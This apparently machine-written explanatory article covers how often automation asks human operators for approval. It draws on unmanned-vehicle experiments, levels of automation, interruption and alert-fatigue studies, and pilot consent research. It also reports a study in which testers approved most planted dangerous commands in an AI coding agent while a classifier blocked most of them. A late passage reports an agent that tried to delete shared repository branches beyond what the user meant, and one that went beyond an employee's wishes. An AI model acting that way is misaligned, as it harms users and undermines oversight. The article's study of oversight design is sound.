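# Letting operators control how often automation asks for approval

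## Approval requests and who decides how often they come

Automation that plans or acts on a person's behalf often stops to ask for approval. Some interfaces let the operator, the person who supervises the automation and answers its requests, decide how often it asks. Someone controlling unmanned vehicles may do this with a dial on a console, and a software developer may do it through an AI coding agent's permission settings.

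In one military simulation, a single operator uses a map to supervise a network of different types of unmanned vehicles, which search for hidden targets, track the ones they find and destroy the hostile ones. The operator studies camera imagery, classifies each new target, answers text messages from a command centre and marks areas to search. A planning program can produce a new schedule for the whole network every few seconds, far faster than anyone could review it. *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles* (Clare, Maere and Cummings, 2012) describes an earlier experiment that notified the operator of better schedules only at set intervals of 30, 45 or 120 seconds, when a button on the map lit up green and a sound played. Pressing the button opened a screen comparing the new schedule with the current one, where the operator could accept the new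 one, reject it or try to modify it.

This arrangement keeps a person involved because planning software is fast but brittle, able to weigh only the variables its designers thought critical. Using the same simulation, Cummings, How and colleagues (2011) found in *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control* that operators who guided the planners improved the system's performance by up to 50%. Tasks that required quick, exact calculation did not benefit significantly from human help.

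### Supervisory control and the approval request

Engineers call this kind of work supervisory control. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, a workshop report for the US National Research Council, give a strict definition. One or more people set the initial conditions for a computer, monitor it, adjust it from time to time and receive information from it. The computer closes a control loop through its own sensors and effectors, which means it measures, acts and measures again without a person in the loop. A looser definition also includes computers that turn an operator's commands into detailed control actions without immediate feedback to the operator. Power plants, modern aircraft and military command systems are examples. According to the report, such a system can never be completely closed, because the supervisor must be able to set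 subgoals.

In an approval request, the automation asks the operator to accept, reject or change a plan or a single action. Approval frequency is how often these requests reach the operator, measured per unit of time on a vehicle console or per step of work for a software agent.

It matters a lot whether a request stops the work while the operator is busy with something else. A blocking request holds up the work until the operator answers. A non-blocking request is closer to a notification, since the work continues whether or not the operator looks at it. The vehicle simulation contains both kinds. If the green button lights up and the operator ignores it, the vehicles continue what they were doing. But an armed aircraft does not fire until the operator confirms that the target is hostile and approves the weapon's release.

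Requests also differ in how much they cover, so their number alone is a poor measure of oversight. A launch approval covers one action, while a schedule approval covers many. The schedule is a list of tasks, which Clare and colleagues call the strategic-level plan, and the software aboard the vehicles works out which vehicle does each task and by what route. Vehicles can also swap tasks and schedule their own refuelling without asking anyone. Accepting a schedule once therefore authorises many actions that the operator never sees individually. This keeps the number of requests down, but the operator has to judge the tasks together, and a bad task can get through because the rest of the list looks sensible.

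### Consent, veto and the levels of automation

The usual vocabulary for who decides what goes back to Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely operated underwater machines. Their scale of ten levels runs from fully manual work to a computer that ignores the person altogether. The original table filled three pages, and most later writers use a condensed version:

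| Level | What the computer does | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Decides and acts alone |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Chooses |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Chooses |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Takes it up or does not |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the operator approves | **Must consent** |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | **May only veto** |
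| 7 | Acts, then always informs the operator | Learns of it afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the operator only if asked | Learns of it by asking |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the operator only if its own logic selects that | May never learn of it |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the operator | Nothing |

Up to level 4, the computer only advises, so nothing happens until a person acts. From level 7 on, the person has no say in the decision. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997), a study of air traffic control, describes level 7 as one where the operator is aware of what the automation did but has no influence over it. Approval requests proper belong to level 5, where the computer does not act if the operator is looking elsewhere and fails to respond. Level 6 is a weaker form of approval because the computer goes ahead in that case.

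How long the veto stays open also matters, and the wording of level 6 has changed on this point. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, went back to the 1978 table and found that the computer was to inform the human "in plenty of time to stop it", whereas the condensed list gives a restricted time. They also observe that the older phrase implies a person watching the computer's ongoing activity. So a veto requires the operator's attention even if they never use it.

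The scale describes who decides on one step, but not how often that step recurs. Johnson and colleagues point out that its original title restricted it to "a single elemental decisive step". An automated system that asks for consent twice an hour is at level 5, and so is one that asks twice a minute, though the two would be very different to work with. Researchers later extended the levels to whole systems and teams, and Sheridan himself remarked that people had taken the published descriptions more seriously than expected.

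Johnson and colleagues also doubt that the levels form a true order. If a computer filters the options and the person has no other way to learn what they were, it is unclear which of them holds the power. The same doubt applies to the operator at the green button, who has full power to approve or reject a schedule but sees only the one the planner proposed.

In aviation the corresponding terms are management by consent and management by exception. Under management by consent the automation cannot act until the pilot has explicitly agreed. Under management by exception it can start actions on its own, and the pilot steps in when something looks wrong. A survey of 206 airline pilots, *Automation management strategies: pilot preferences and operational experiences*, asked about both, and about full automation as well. The pilots strongly preferred management by consent, and the reason they gave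 most often was control. Their preferences moved towards management by exception when time pressure and workload were high and when the task was less critical. The survey measured what pilots said they wanted, which is weaker evidence than how well they fly under either arrangement. Still, if the same people want to be asked in some conditions and left alone in others, any single fixed rule will be wrong for them part of the time. (78.2% of them also reported that automation had surprised them at some point, so the wish for control does not come out of nowhere.)

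### Who holds the setting

The simplest arrangement is for the designer to set how often the automation asks for approval. In the earlier vehicle experiment, requests came at fixed intervals of 30, 45 or 120 seconds. Operators could not change the interval, but they could open the comparison screen at any time.

In adaptable automation, the operator changes the settings during use. In their later experiment, Clare and colleagues added a dial to the map display that let operators set the interval between prompts from 1 to 360 seconds or turn the prompts off. In adaptive automation, the system changes its own settings during use. Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes (2012) describe adaptive systems as tracking and sensing information about their users, the users' current tasks and the environment. An adaptive planner might lengthen the interval between prompts when the operator has been busy for most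 of the last few minutes, and shorten it in a lull. The usual purpose of both kinds of automation is to keep the operator from being overloaded or bored.

Researchers use these names inconsistently. Clare and colleagues use "adjustable autonomy" for changes that the operator starts and reserve "adaptive automation" for those that the computer starts. Johnson and colleagues list sliding autonomy, flexible autonomy and dynamic task allocation alongside these two, and treat all five as versions of one idea. Sheridan (2011) wrote *Adaptive Automation, Level of Automation, Allocation Authority, Supervisory Control, and Adaptive Control* to sharpen the distinctions. The most important one for approval requests is between the level of automation, which is how much the computer does, and allocation authority, which is who gets to assign the work. For example, a system can run at level 5 because its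 designer fixed it there or because its operator chose that level this morning.

An operator who can change how often the automation asks for approval never has full control over the setting, because someone else chose its range, its starting value and the kinds of request it covers. In the vehicle simulation, the setting affects prompts about new schedules but not weapon launches. Weapon launches are a floor, meaning a class of actions that needs approval at every setting.

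### Prompting rate and autonomy

Clare and colleagues argue that changing how often the system asks for approval in the vehicle simulation does not change how autonomous the vehicles are. They call the prompting dial "subtly different" from both adjustable autonomy and adaptive automation, because neither the operator nor the computer is adjusting the vehicles' autonomy. At every setting, the vehicles keep executing the last plan the operator approved, with the same freedom to rearrange the details among themselves.

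The vehicles divide up their tasks without waiting for the operator, and the prompting interval plays no part in the procedure. According to Cummings and colleagues, the software aboard each vehicle picks the set of tasks that would bring it the highest reward and bids on each one. The bid equals the improvement that the task would make to the score of the vehicle's own plan. Neighbouring vehicles then exchange bids, and each task goes to the highest bidder. The vehicles repeat these two steps until no two of them claim the same task. They can carry out their plans even when the link to the ground station drops out.

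The interval between prompts affects how old the approved plan can become. With prompts every 120 seconds, a better schedule can go unseen for nearly two minutes unless the operator looks for it, while the vehicles work through the older task list.

Whether the dial changes the vehicles' autonomy depends on the sense of the word. Johnson and colleagues distinguish self-sufficiency, the ability to operate without outside help, from self-directedness, the degree of freedom from outside control. The dial doesn't change the vehicles' self-sufficiency or their permissions, and permissions are what Clare and colleagues meant. But a network that runs for six minutes between human reviews is, in practice, under looser control than one that a person checks every thirty seconds. Clare and colleagues' distinction is therefore sound for what the vehicles may do but weaker for how closely anyone is watching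 them.

Others have distinguished the two quantities in more general terms. Shneiderman (2020) puts the level of automation and the level of human control on separate axes and argues that designers should aim for high levels of both. The National Research Council likewise distinguishes autonomy from authority, meaning the power to carry out functions that the operator cannot override. Its example is the software that keeps an airliner within safe flight limits. On the Airbus A320, the crew can override this protection only by turning off certain flight control computers, while the MD-11 and the Boeing 777 have soft limits that the crew can override directly.

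Turning down the prompts on the vehicle console leaves every permission unchanged, but when requests are blocking, asking less often also gives the automation more autonomy. Suppose an AI coding agent stops before an action and waits for its user to reply. A job takes 40 actions of 5 seconds each, and the user needs 20 seconds to answer a request. If the agent asks before every action, the job takes 200 seconds of work and 800 seconds of waiting. If the user changes a permission setting so that the agent asks before only 4 actions, the waiting falls to 80 seconds. But the other 36 actions now run without anyone's specific consent, which moves them from level 5 to level 7 or beyond on the Sheridan and Verplank scale. The user could have saved that time without losing those checks only if each approval had covered more actions.

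This difference affects what an operator gains and loses by controlling the setting. Operators know things a designer cannot know in advance, such as how busy they are and how much is at stake in the current task, and the pilots' answers suggest they would use that knowledge. But the setting is also one more thing to manage, and Clare and colleagues concede that dividing attention between the mission and the choice of a prompting rate may have hidden drawbacks. Operators can also choose badly. On the vehicle console, a bad choice means too many interruptions or an outdated plan. With an agent that halts for each answer, it can mean that the agent takes actions the operator would have refused.

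## Workload when the system fixes the rate of requests

The experiment with fixed prompts every 30, 45 or 120 seconds used a simulation called OPS-USERS. The name stands for Onboard Planning System for UxVs Supporting Expeditionary Reconnaissance and Surveillance, where a UxV is an unmanned vehicle of any type. People have used the same displays to control small real aircraft and ground vehicles.

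### A mission in OPS-USERS

The operator has four vehicles: a rotary-wing drone, a fixed-wing drone, an unmanned boat and an armed drone. The targets keep moving along paths that neither the operator nor the vehicles know. During a mission, the following steps recur and overlap:

1. **Search.** The software divides the map into cells and estimates the probability that each one hides an undiscovered target. When a vehicle observes a fraction *f* of a cell, the software multiplies that probability by 1 − *f*. A cell with a 20% chance drops to 10% once a vehicle has seen half of it. Each vehicle plans its search path only four waypoints ahead, because the computation grows exponentially with the length of the path. The operator can make up for this by marking a distant area as a search task.
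2. **Identify.** When a vehicle finds a target, the operator labels it hostile, unknown or friendly and gives it a priority.
3. **Track.** The vehicles return to known targets from time to time, since the uncertainty about a target's position grows while no vehicle observes it. If the uncertainty grows too large, the target counts as lost and the vehicles have to find it again.
4. **Replan.** When the green button lights up, the operator can open the comparison screen and decide on the planner's new schedule.
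5. **Destroy.** The armed drone follows a hostile target until the operator approves the launch.

The comparison screen shows three shapes, for the current schedule, the proposed schedule and the operator's working version. Each shape fills with colour according to how much area the vehicles would search and how many tasks of each priority they would carry out, so the fullest shape marks the best plan. To edit a schedule, the operator drags an unassigned task into a triangle labelled "assign", and the planner tries to fit it in. If the vehicles lack the time or fuel, or more important tasks take precedence, the task moves back out of the triangle. In the experiment, the map and the comparison screen shared one display and appeared one at a time, so operators could not see the map while replanning.

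The planner can usually find a theoretically better schedule about every 10 seconds. The researchers held these schedules back until the next prompt was due, and prompt timing varied around the set interval with a standard deviation of about 5 seconds. Cummings and colleagues acknowledge that new plans would probably arrive less regularly in actual use.

### The fixed-interval experiment

Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010), in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, studied how faster replanning affects the operator's workload and the mission. The 31 participants trained for about half an hour with a slide tutorial and a practice session. Each then completed three ten-minute sessions, one at each replanning interval, in an order that varied between participants. The sessions used different scenarios of about equal difficulty.

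The main measure of workload was utilization, the share of the mission during which an operator was busy. Operators counted as busy when they were creating search tasks, identifying targets, approving launches, answering messages or replanning, but not when they were only watching the map. Earlier research on single operators controlling several vehicles had found that performance can drop significantly when utilization exceeds 70%. The researchers also recorded the area searched, the targets found, the hostile targets destroyed and other measures of mission performance.

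The authors concluded that rapid replanning can cause high workload and ultimately poorer performance by the whole system. Looking back on the experiment, Clare and colleagues also report that shorter fixed intervals raised utilization. They add that about 35% of participants said in surveys that the automated planner frustrated them. That figure doesn't directly measure annoyance at the prompts, since a planner can also frustrate people by proposing poor schedules.

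The journal published a two-page correction, *Erratum* (Cummings, Clare and Hart, 2010), in its next issue. Anyone reusing exact figures from the original paper should read both.

### Operators who followed the prompts and those who did not

Participants were told to evaluate the planner's schedules whenever prompted. A cluster analysis showed that only nine of the 31 did so. The researchers called these nine "consenters", though they agreed only to look at the proposed schedules and changed them about a third of the time. The other 22 either largely ignored the prompts or followed them only some of the time. Clare and colleagues reported that at least a third of participants ignored the preset intervals.

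The operators who worked with the planner performed better and had lower workload than those who ignored it. Cummings and colleagues (2010) explain the higher workload by noting that operators who ignored the prompts also imposed rapid replans of their own. Skipping a prompt saves no time if the operator opens the same screen a few seconds later.

According to Clare and colleagues, operators given the longest interval generally could not wait the full 120 seconds between replans, possibly because they were bored. They also had a practical reason to replan early, because the vehicles don't receive new tracking and attack tasks until the operator approves a schedule that includes them. Someone who has just labelled a target hostile may not want to wait for the next prompt. A slow fixed rate therefore doesn't stop operators from replanning more often than the system prompts them to.

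The participants sorted themselves into the two groups, so these results don't prove that following prompts makes people perform better. The nine consenters played more video games than average and had no military experience, while participants with military experience tended to have negative attitudes towards unmanned vehicles. Someone who is good at video games might both follow the planner's prompts and find more targets, without the first causing the second. Random assignment would be needed to test whether following prompts improves performance.

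Among these nine participants, the interval had a weaker effect than the paper's overall conclusion might suggest. In the 2011 analysis by Cummings and colleagues, the participants' utilization averaged 44%, far below the 70% mark, and did not differ significantly between intervals (p = 0.08). With so few people, the test could easily have missed a real difference. Participants searched less area and found fewer targets at 30 seconds than at 120, while 45 seconds was about as good as 120. These pairwise comparisons are only suggestive, because the overall test for an effect of interval was not significant for either measure. Participants destroyed about the same number of hostile targets at every interval.

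As a control in the same analysis, one person played a perfectly obedient operator in 27 trials, nine at each interval, accepting every proposed schedule and never adding a search task. Each response generally took less than half a second, so this person had almost no replanning workload. The area searched still rose as the interval got longer. The researchers think this is probably because vehicles search when they have no other task, and less frequent replanning delays the release of new tracking and attack tasks, leaving more time for searching. So part of the advantage of a longer interval may not come from reducing the operator's workload.

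*Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles* (Clare, 2013) describes a later, busier experiment that shows the workload effect more clearly. In it, 31 operators each ran two ten-minute missions, one with prompts every 30 seconds and one with prompts every 45. Compared with another OPS-USERS experiment, the missions had twice as many targets, vehicles that were five times as fast, and 71% more chat messages. Average utilization stayed above 70% for almost the entire mission with 30-second prompts, but exceeded 70% only briefly at the start with 45-second prompts.

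The extra prompts at the 30-second interval made operators busier, and they intervened more often, but mission performance did not differ significantly between the two intervals. Clare takes this as support for the idea that interventions become less effective once workload gets too high. A simpler possible explanation is that a schedule that arrives 15 seconds sooner is hardly better than the one already running.

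### How much time the prompts take

Simple arithmetic shows why the interval can matter so much. Suppose an operator answers every prompt for 15 minutes and each comparison takes 10 seconds. The last column adds 5 seconds per prompt for getting back to the previous task. The 10-second and 5-second figures are assumed, not measured.

| Prompting interval | Prompts in 15 minutes | Share of time at 10 seconds each | Share with 5 seconds added for switching |
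|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 30 | 33% | 50% |
| 45 seconds | 20 | 22% | 33% |
| 120 seconds | 7.5 | 8% | 12.5% |

If a comparison takes *c* seconds, switching takes *s* seconds and prompts arrive every *T* seconds, the prompts take up (*c* + *s*)/*T* of the operator's time. The experiment's ten-minute sessions would have contained about 20, 13 and 5 prompts, but the percentages are the same. If the planner had offered a schedule every 10 seconds, as it usually could, the comparisons alone would have taken all of the operator's time.

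The effect on operators also depends on how busy they already are. In Clare's high-load experiment, work unrelated to scheduling took up roughly 45% of operators' time. Adding the assumed 10 seconds per prompt gives 78% at the 30-second interval and 67% at the 45-second interval, on either side of the 70% mark. The observed averages were similar, though partly by luck, because operators also spent time creating search tasks. An operator with little else to do could handle 30-second prompts and stay well below 70%.

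The calculation assumes that people answer every prompt and never replan without one, but the experiment showed that both assumptions are wrong for many operators. It also treats every comparison as equally long, although accepting an obviously better schedule takes less time than trying to fit in three more tasks. Its largest omission, at least in the 10-second column, is the time operators lose when they switch tasks.

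### The cost of switching tasks

If a prompt arrives while an operator is studying camera imagery to decide whether a target is hostile, the operator has to stop, remember how far the decision had got, open the comparison screen and work out what the three schedules would do. Afterwards, they have to find the target again, recall what they had noticed about it and check what changed on the map in the meantime. The prompt therefore adds more work than comparing the schedules alone.

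Some of this strain begins before any prompt arrives. Clare and colleagues point out that operators have to concentrate on their main task while staying ready for alerts, and that the mental strain of dividing their attention hurts the whole system's performance. Utilization would leave out much of this strain because it does not count monitoring as busy time, and an operator who spends five seconds looking over the map to find their place again is monitoring. Two operators with the same utilization could therefore be under quite different strain if one switches tasks four times as often.

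Each extra second an operator needs to recover from switching tasks takes up 3.3% of their time when prompts come every 30 seconds, but only 0.8% when they come every 120 seconds. Recovery time also depends on when the prompt arrives. An operator interrupted between two tasks may need almost none, while one interrupted halfway through a decision may have to start over.

Interruptions can cause errors as well as delay. McFarlane (2002), in *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People in Human–Computer Interaction*, describes interruptions as an unavoidable side effect of some important kinds of computer work, such as watching for unscheduled changes, supervising autonomous services in the background, and occasional communication with other people. An OPS-USERS operator does all three at once. McFarlane also argues that people have strong natural abilities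 to manage several activities at the same time if they have certain kinds of control.

### Four ways to time an interruption

McFarlane's comparison covers four methods of deciding when an interruption reaches a person:

- **Immediate:** the interruption comes without notice, and the person has to deal with it at once. On the vehicle console, the comparison screen would open by itself over the map.
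- **Negotiated:** the system announces that something is waiting, and the person has some control over when to deal with it. A lit button that the operator can leave until the current target is classified works this way.
- **Mediated:** an intermediary, such as a software assistant, decides when to pass the interruption on. It might hold back a new schedule until the operator has finished typing a message.
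- **Scheduled:** interruptions come at times arranged in advance, such as every 45 seconds.

In his doctoral dissertation, *Interruption of People in Human-Computer Interaction*, McFarlane (1998) tested a hypothesis about how a machine should coordinate its interruptions. He built a computer task that made people handle several activities at once and ran it with 18 men and 18 women. The results conclusively supported his main hypothesis but gave only mixed support to the more specific ones, which he took as a sign of trade-offs between the coordination methods.

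Such trade-offs could arise on the vehicle console. An immediate interruption would get the operator to look at a new schedule quickly, but it could break off a decision about a target. Negotiation would let the operator finish that decision first, though they might put off the schedule until it was out of date. A mediator could avoid both problems only if it correctly estimated how busy the operator was. A timetable would let operators anticipate the next interruption, but it would come regardless of what they were doing.

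The fixed prompts in the 2010 experiment were scheduled interruptions, but they left some room for negotiation. The operator could delay pressing the green button, ignore it or replan before it lit up, and many participants used that freedom. They could not stop the next light and sound from coming on time. At the 30-second setting, an operator who had decided not to look at schedules for the next two minutes would still hear four alerts.

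Letting the operator set the interval, as with the dial in the later experiment, moves the arrangement further towards negotiation. The operator can ask for fewer prompts before a busy period and more when things are quiet, but can't negotiate the timing of each prompt. Once they have chosen 60 seconds, the next alert comes when the timer runs out, even if they are in the middle of deciding whether to approve a weapon launch.

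## What frequent requests do to the attention each one gets

An operator can answer an approval request without thinking about it. In the vehicle simulation, the person who played a perfectly obedient operator usually accepted a new schedule in less than half a second, far too quickly to compare it with the old one. The records of those missions would still show that someone had approved every schedule.

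Workload is hard to calculate from prompt frequency alone, because operators who cannot change the prompting interval can still spend less time on each prompt by reading less. Someone who gets very frequent prompts may therefore have only a moderate workload because they have stopped looking closely.

### Why operators stop reading

Habituation is the weakening of a person's response to a repeated signal. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, scanned people's brains and tracked their eyes while showing them computer security warnings over a five-day working week. Attention fell as the warnings were repeated, then recovered at least partly between days. In a second, three-week experiment, people installing apps on mobile devices heeded permission warnings less and less. In both experiments, warnings whose appearance kept changing lost less of their effect.

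People also have a practical reason to stop reading if nearly every request is harmless. Suppose that one in 500 requests from a coding agent is dangerous and that reading a request properly takes 20 seconds. A user who catches every dangerous request then spends nearly three hours reading for each one. Skipping the reading is sensible if the typical mistake takes ten minutes to undo, but three hours of reading is worthwhile if it prevents the deletion of a customer database. The user has to decide how closely to read each request before knowing how much damage it could do.

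Experience does little to correct the habit of approving requests unread. Approving a harmless request unread has the same result as approving it after careful study, so a user who stops reading may go for weeks without any sign that something has changed.

Evidence from medicine suggests that the number of alerts and how often they repeat can affect people's responses more than how long they have been seeing them. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system*, analysed three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians. The likelihood that a clinician accepted a reminder about recommended care dropped by 30% with each additional reminder in the same patient visit. It also dropped by 10% with each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated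 an earlier one for the same patient. The clinicians' workload made no difference. Their response to newly introduced reminders would have declined over time if they had simply become desensitised, but it did not.

These are associations in ordinary medical records. Patients who trigger many reminders are often sicker, and a doctor may have good reason to put off a routine test during such a visit. Still, the results count against the idea that people tire at a steady rate regardless of what the system shows them.

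The operator's main task also draws attention away from requests, and its effect depends on whether the request is blocking. When a coding agent has stopped to wait for an answer, approving is the quickest way to restart the work, because refusing means thinking of an alternative and explaining it. On the vehicle console, the vehicles keep moving without an answer, so the quickest response to a prompt is to ignore it, as many operators did. Someone absorbed in another task will therefore tend to approve blocking requests without reading them and leave non-blocking ones unanswered.

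### Pilots who approved conflicts they had not noticed

The airline pilots who preferred management by consent mostly gave control as their reason. But being asked for approval gives pilots control only if they can tell when to refuse. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested this with 30 Boeing 757 pilots. Each flew eight descents while responding to clearances (instructions from air traffic control). Every descent contained a different conflict that gave the pilot a reason to refuse what the automation proposed or to step in.

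An earlier paper, Olson and Sarter (1999), in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, divides such conflicts into two types:

- **Goal conflicts** lie in the clearance itself. It may clash with a regulation or another restriction on the flight, or it may be impossible, such as an instruction to descend to an altitude above the aircraft.
- **Implementation conflicts** arise when the automation carries out a clearance badly. It may do less than the pilot expects, do more, or do the job in an undesirable way.

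The pilots often failed to detect the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so let the automation go ahead. They did particularly badly on implementation conflicts, and were most likely to miss one when the automation did more than they expected.

*Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) describes how some flight computers respond to a change of landing runway by deleting the altitude restrictions the crew had entered for the descent. The designers assumed that a new runway usually means landing in the opposite direction, which calls for a new descent profile. But if the aircraft is only moving to a parallel runway, controllers still expect it to meet the old restrictions. Pilots often don't notice the deletion because they have no reason to look for it. They tend to check the instruments that would confirm what they expect, and those would show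 the correct new runway.

Operators may also miss an error after opening the right display. In one simulator study that Olson describes, nearly 25% of the pilots who opened the page with the information needed to detect an error missed it. The page was full of numbers that looked alike.

Olson also reports on a 1999 simulator study in which a system loaded clearances into the flight computers automatically. Pilots who used it knew less about the current state of the aircraft and were less likely to notice a clearance to "descend" to a higher altitude. When the aircraft unexpectedly climbed, they reacted late or tackled the wrong problem, for example by trying to fix an autopilot they presumed was faulty. Typing in an altitude at least makes a pilot read it, and automatic loading removed that step.

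Trust was less obviously connected to these failures. In his doctoral dissertation, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, Olson (1999) found that high trust in air traffic control and low trust in the automation both contributed to poor detection. The second result is surprising, since one might expect a pilot who distrusts a machine to check it more closely. It means that complacency about the automation probably doesn't explain all the missed conflicts.

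Habituation is also an unlikely explanation. The trained pilots flew eight descents, each with a conflict, so they had far more reason for suspicion than on a normal flight. Olson and Sarter attribute the failures to poor feedback from the automation and to the pilots' difficulty predicting what it would do. Asking for approval less often would remove neither cause, but it could leave more time for each answer, and time pressure was one of the things that made detection worse.

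### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic's post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (7 August 2026) reports a much larger experiment, with the company's AI coding agent. In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before it runs a command that no existing rule allows. In auto mode, a classifier, which is a separate automated check, judges such actions instead.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what it described as a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of a single permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it never ran anything dangerous, because only the displayed text had changed.

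The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The classifier stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the remaining figures in this table follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester rejected** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

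The testers would have added almost nothing as a second check. They caught six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier let through. Requiring both to approve a command would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%, but it would have meant a prompt for every action.

Testers also stopped fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat.

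In ordinary use, people reject about 3% of Claude Code's permission prompts. If the testers rejected harmless prompts at a similar rate, those who had already seen 50 of them were barely more likely to refuse a dangerous command than a harmless one. This comparison is rough because the testers and ordinary users are different groups.

### Limits of the tester study

The results come from the company that sells the product, in a post announcing that the automated check would become the default. An outside vendor recorded the testers' answers, which is some protection, but no one appears to have replicated the study independently. A month earlier, Anthropic's Cat Wu told a conference audience that the main risks were "far lower than the average human reviewer", according to Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI. Wu may already have seen the data, since she also promised to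 publish evaluations within weeks.

The only outside evidence concerns the classifier. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an earlier test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found that the classifier missed significantly more than Anthropic had reported, particularly because it did not check file edits.

Software that compares each action with what the user asked for should easily catch a clearly dangerous command dropped into an unrelated coding task. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, gives results for a harder and more realistic set of 52 actions in which the agent really had gone beyond what an employee wanted. The classifier missed 17% of them, or about nine. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. With only 52 cases, the true rate could be a good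 deal higher or lower.

The study environment could have biased the results in either direction. People who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual. But these testers had no code of their own to lose, and some may reasonably have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. They also lacked what a developer knows about their own project, such as which folder holds the only copy of something. The 13.6% detection rate is therefore good evidence that people can click through an obvious danger, but a poor estimate of how often a developer would do so at work.

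Anthropic had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. The difference is consistent with the experiment, but users chose their own mode. Those who kept manual approval may have done so because their work was riskier, which would produce more harm even if they read every prompt.

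Detection rates also leave out false alarms. A tester who refused everything would have stopped 100% of the dangerous commands but got no work done. The post does not give the share of harmless commands that the testers or the classifier refused in the experiment. In the March tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents, so it was not refusing everything, but those tests used a different set of actions and an earlier version of the software.

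The decline from 17% to 5% needs more caution than the overall result. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so nobody's attention was measured twice. The testers who saw it after 50 or more prompts were different people from those who saw it early. Fast clickers get through more prompts, and they may have been less careful from the start. Assigning the command's position at random would have removed this problem if every tester had reached the assigned position, but the post doesn't describe such a procedure. It also doesn't give the group sizes. If 60 testers had seen 50 or more prompts, for instance, a 5% rate would mean three people.

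Even if habituation during the session caused the entire decline, it would explain only a small part of the failure, because testers who met the command early still approved it about 83% of the time. They may have brought the habit from other software, expected the environment to protect them, or not understood the command. If habituation did cause the entire decline, sparing a user the first 50 prompts would have raised the chance of catching the next dangerous one from about one in 20 to about one in six.

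Consistent with these doubts, Anthropic conceded in the March post that moving to the classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who manually approves every action carefully. The August post compares the classifier with an average user instead, but still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production systems. That advice assumes that people pay attention when a request is rare and obviously important. The experiment did not test this assumption, because no group received only a few important requests.

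### Why people reject plans more often than commands

Some of the best evidence on rarer and larger requests comes from ordinary use of the same product. According to Anthropic, users approve 97% of the prompts for individual actions but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. In March, the company put the approval rate for prompts at 93%. It doesn't explain the difference between the two approval rates, which could come from a change in the users, the prompts or the way of counting.

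A high approval rate proves little by itself. If five requests in 1,000 are dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.5% of all requests. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but argues that a 97% approval rate suggests many users click by reflex. The tester study makes this more believable because people in it approved commands they should have refused. The gap between 3% and 39% is harder to interpret.

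People may simply read plans more carefully than commands. Users usually see a plan before the work begins, when deciding what to do is their main task and there is nothing to interrupt. The plan is written in ordinary language and is easy to change at that stage. Commands come up in the middle of the job and often take effort to decode.

But plans may also need changing more often. A plan contains design choices, and a user can reject it for reasons unrelated to safety, such as wanting to keep an old file format or tackle another problem first. A single command that follows from an agreed plan leaves much less to disagree about. The vehicle operators who followed their prompts changed about a third of the schedules they looked at, but that doesn't mean a third of those schedules were dangerous.

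A plan's size alone could produce much of the difference. Suppose a user objects to 3% of individual actions and reads each step of a plan with the same care. If the objections are independent, the chance of objecting to at least one of *n* steps is 1 − 0.97ⁿ, or about 39% for 16 steps. The close match is partly luck, because real plans don't list their commands one by one and objections tend to cluster. But the calculation shows that users could reject plans much more often than individual actions without giving each step more attention.

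These explanations have different consequences for a designer who wants to ask less often about larger units of work. If people read plans more carefully, replacing 20 prompts with one plan would improve oversight as well as save time. If people mostly reject plans over matters of taste, the larger request would still help the agent build what the user wants, but the 39% would be no assurance that people would notice a dangerous step. If size explains the gap, combining requests would save clicks, but the chance of noticing any particular problem would stay about the same.

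A plan also cannot show every problem in advance. In a case that Anthropic adapted from its incident log, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of development in a code repository. The agent listed branches on the shared server and tried to delete them, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. The line "delete old branches" would have looked fine in a plan because it gives only the goal, and the danger appears only in the command. In Olson and Sarter's terms, this is an implementation conflict in which the automation does more than the person expected, the kind that pilots were most likely to miss.

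An experiment could separate the explanations by randomly assigning testers to review either single prompts or plans of different lengths, with the same dangerous step planted in each. If testers caught the step more often in a plan, fewer and larger requests would be safer as well as quicker. If they missed it just as often, larger requests would only save time.

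## The experiment that let operators set the interval
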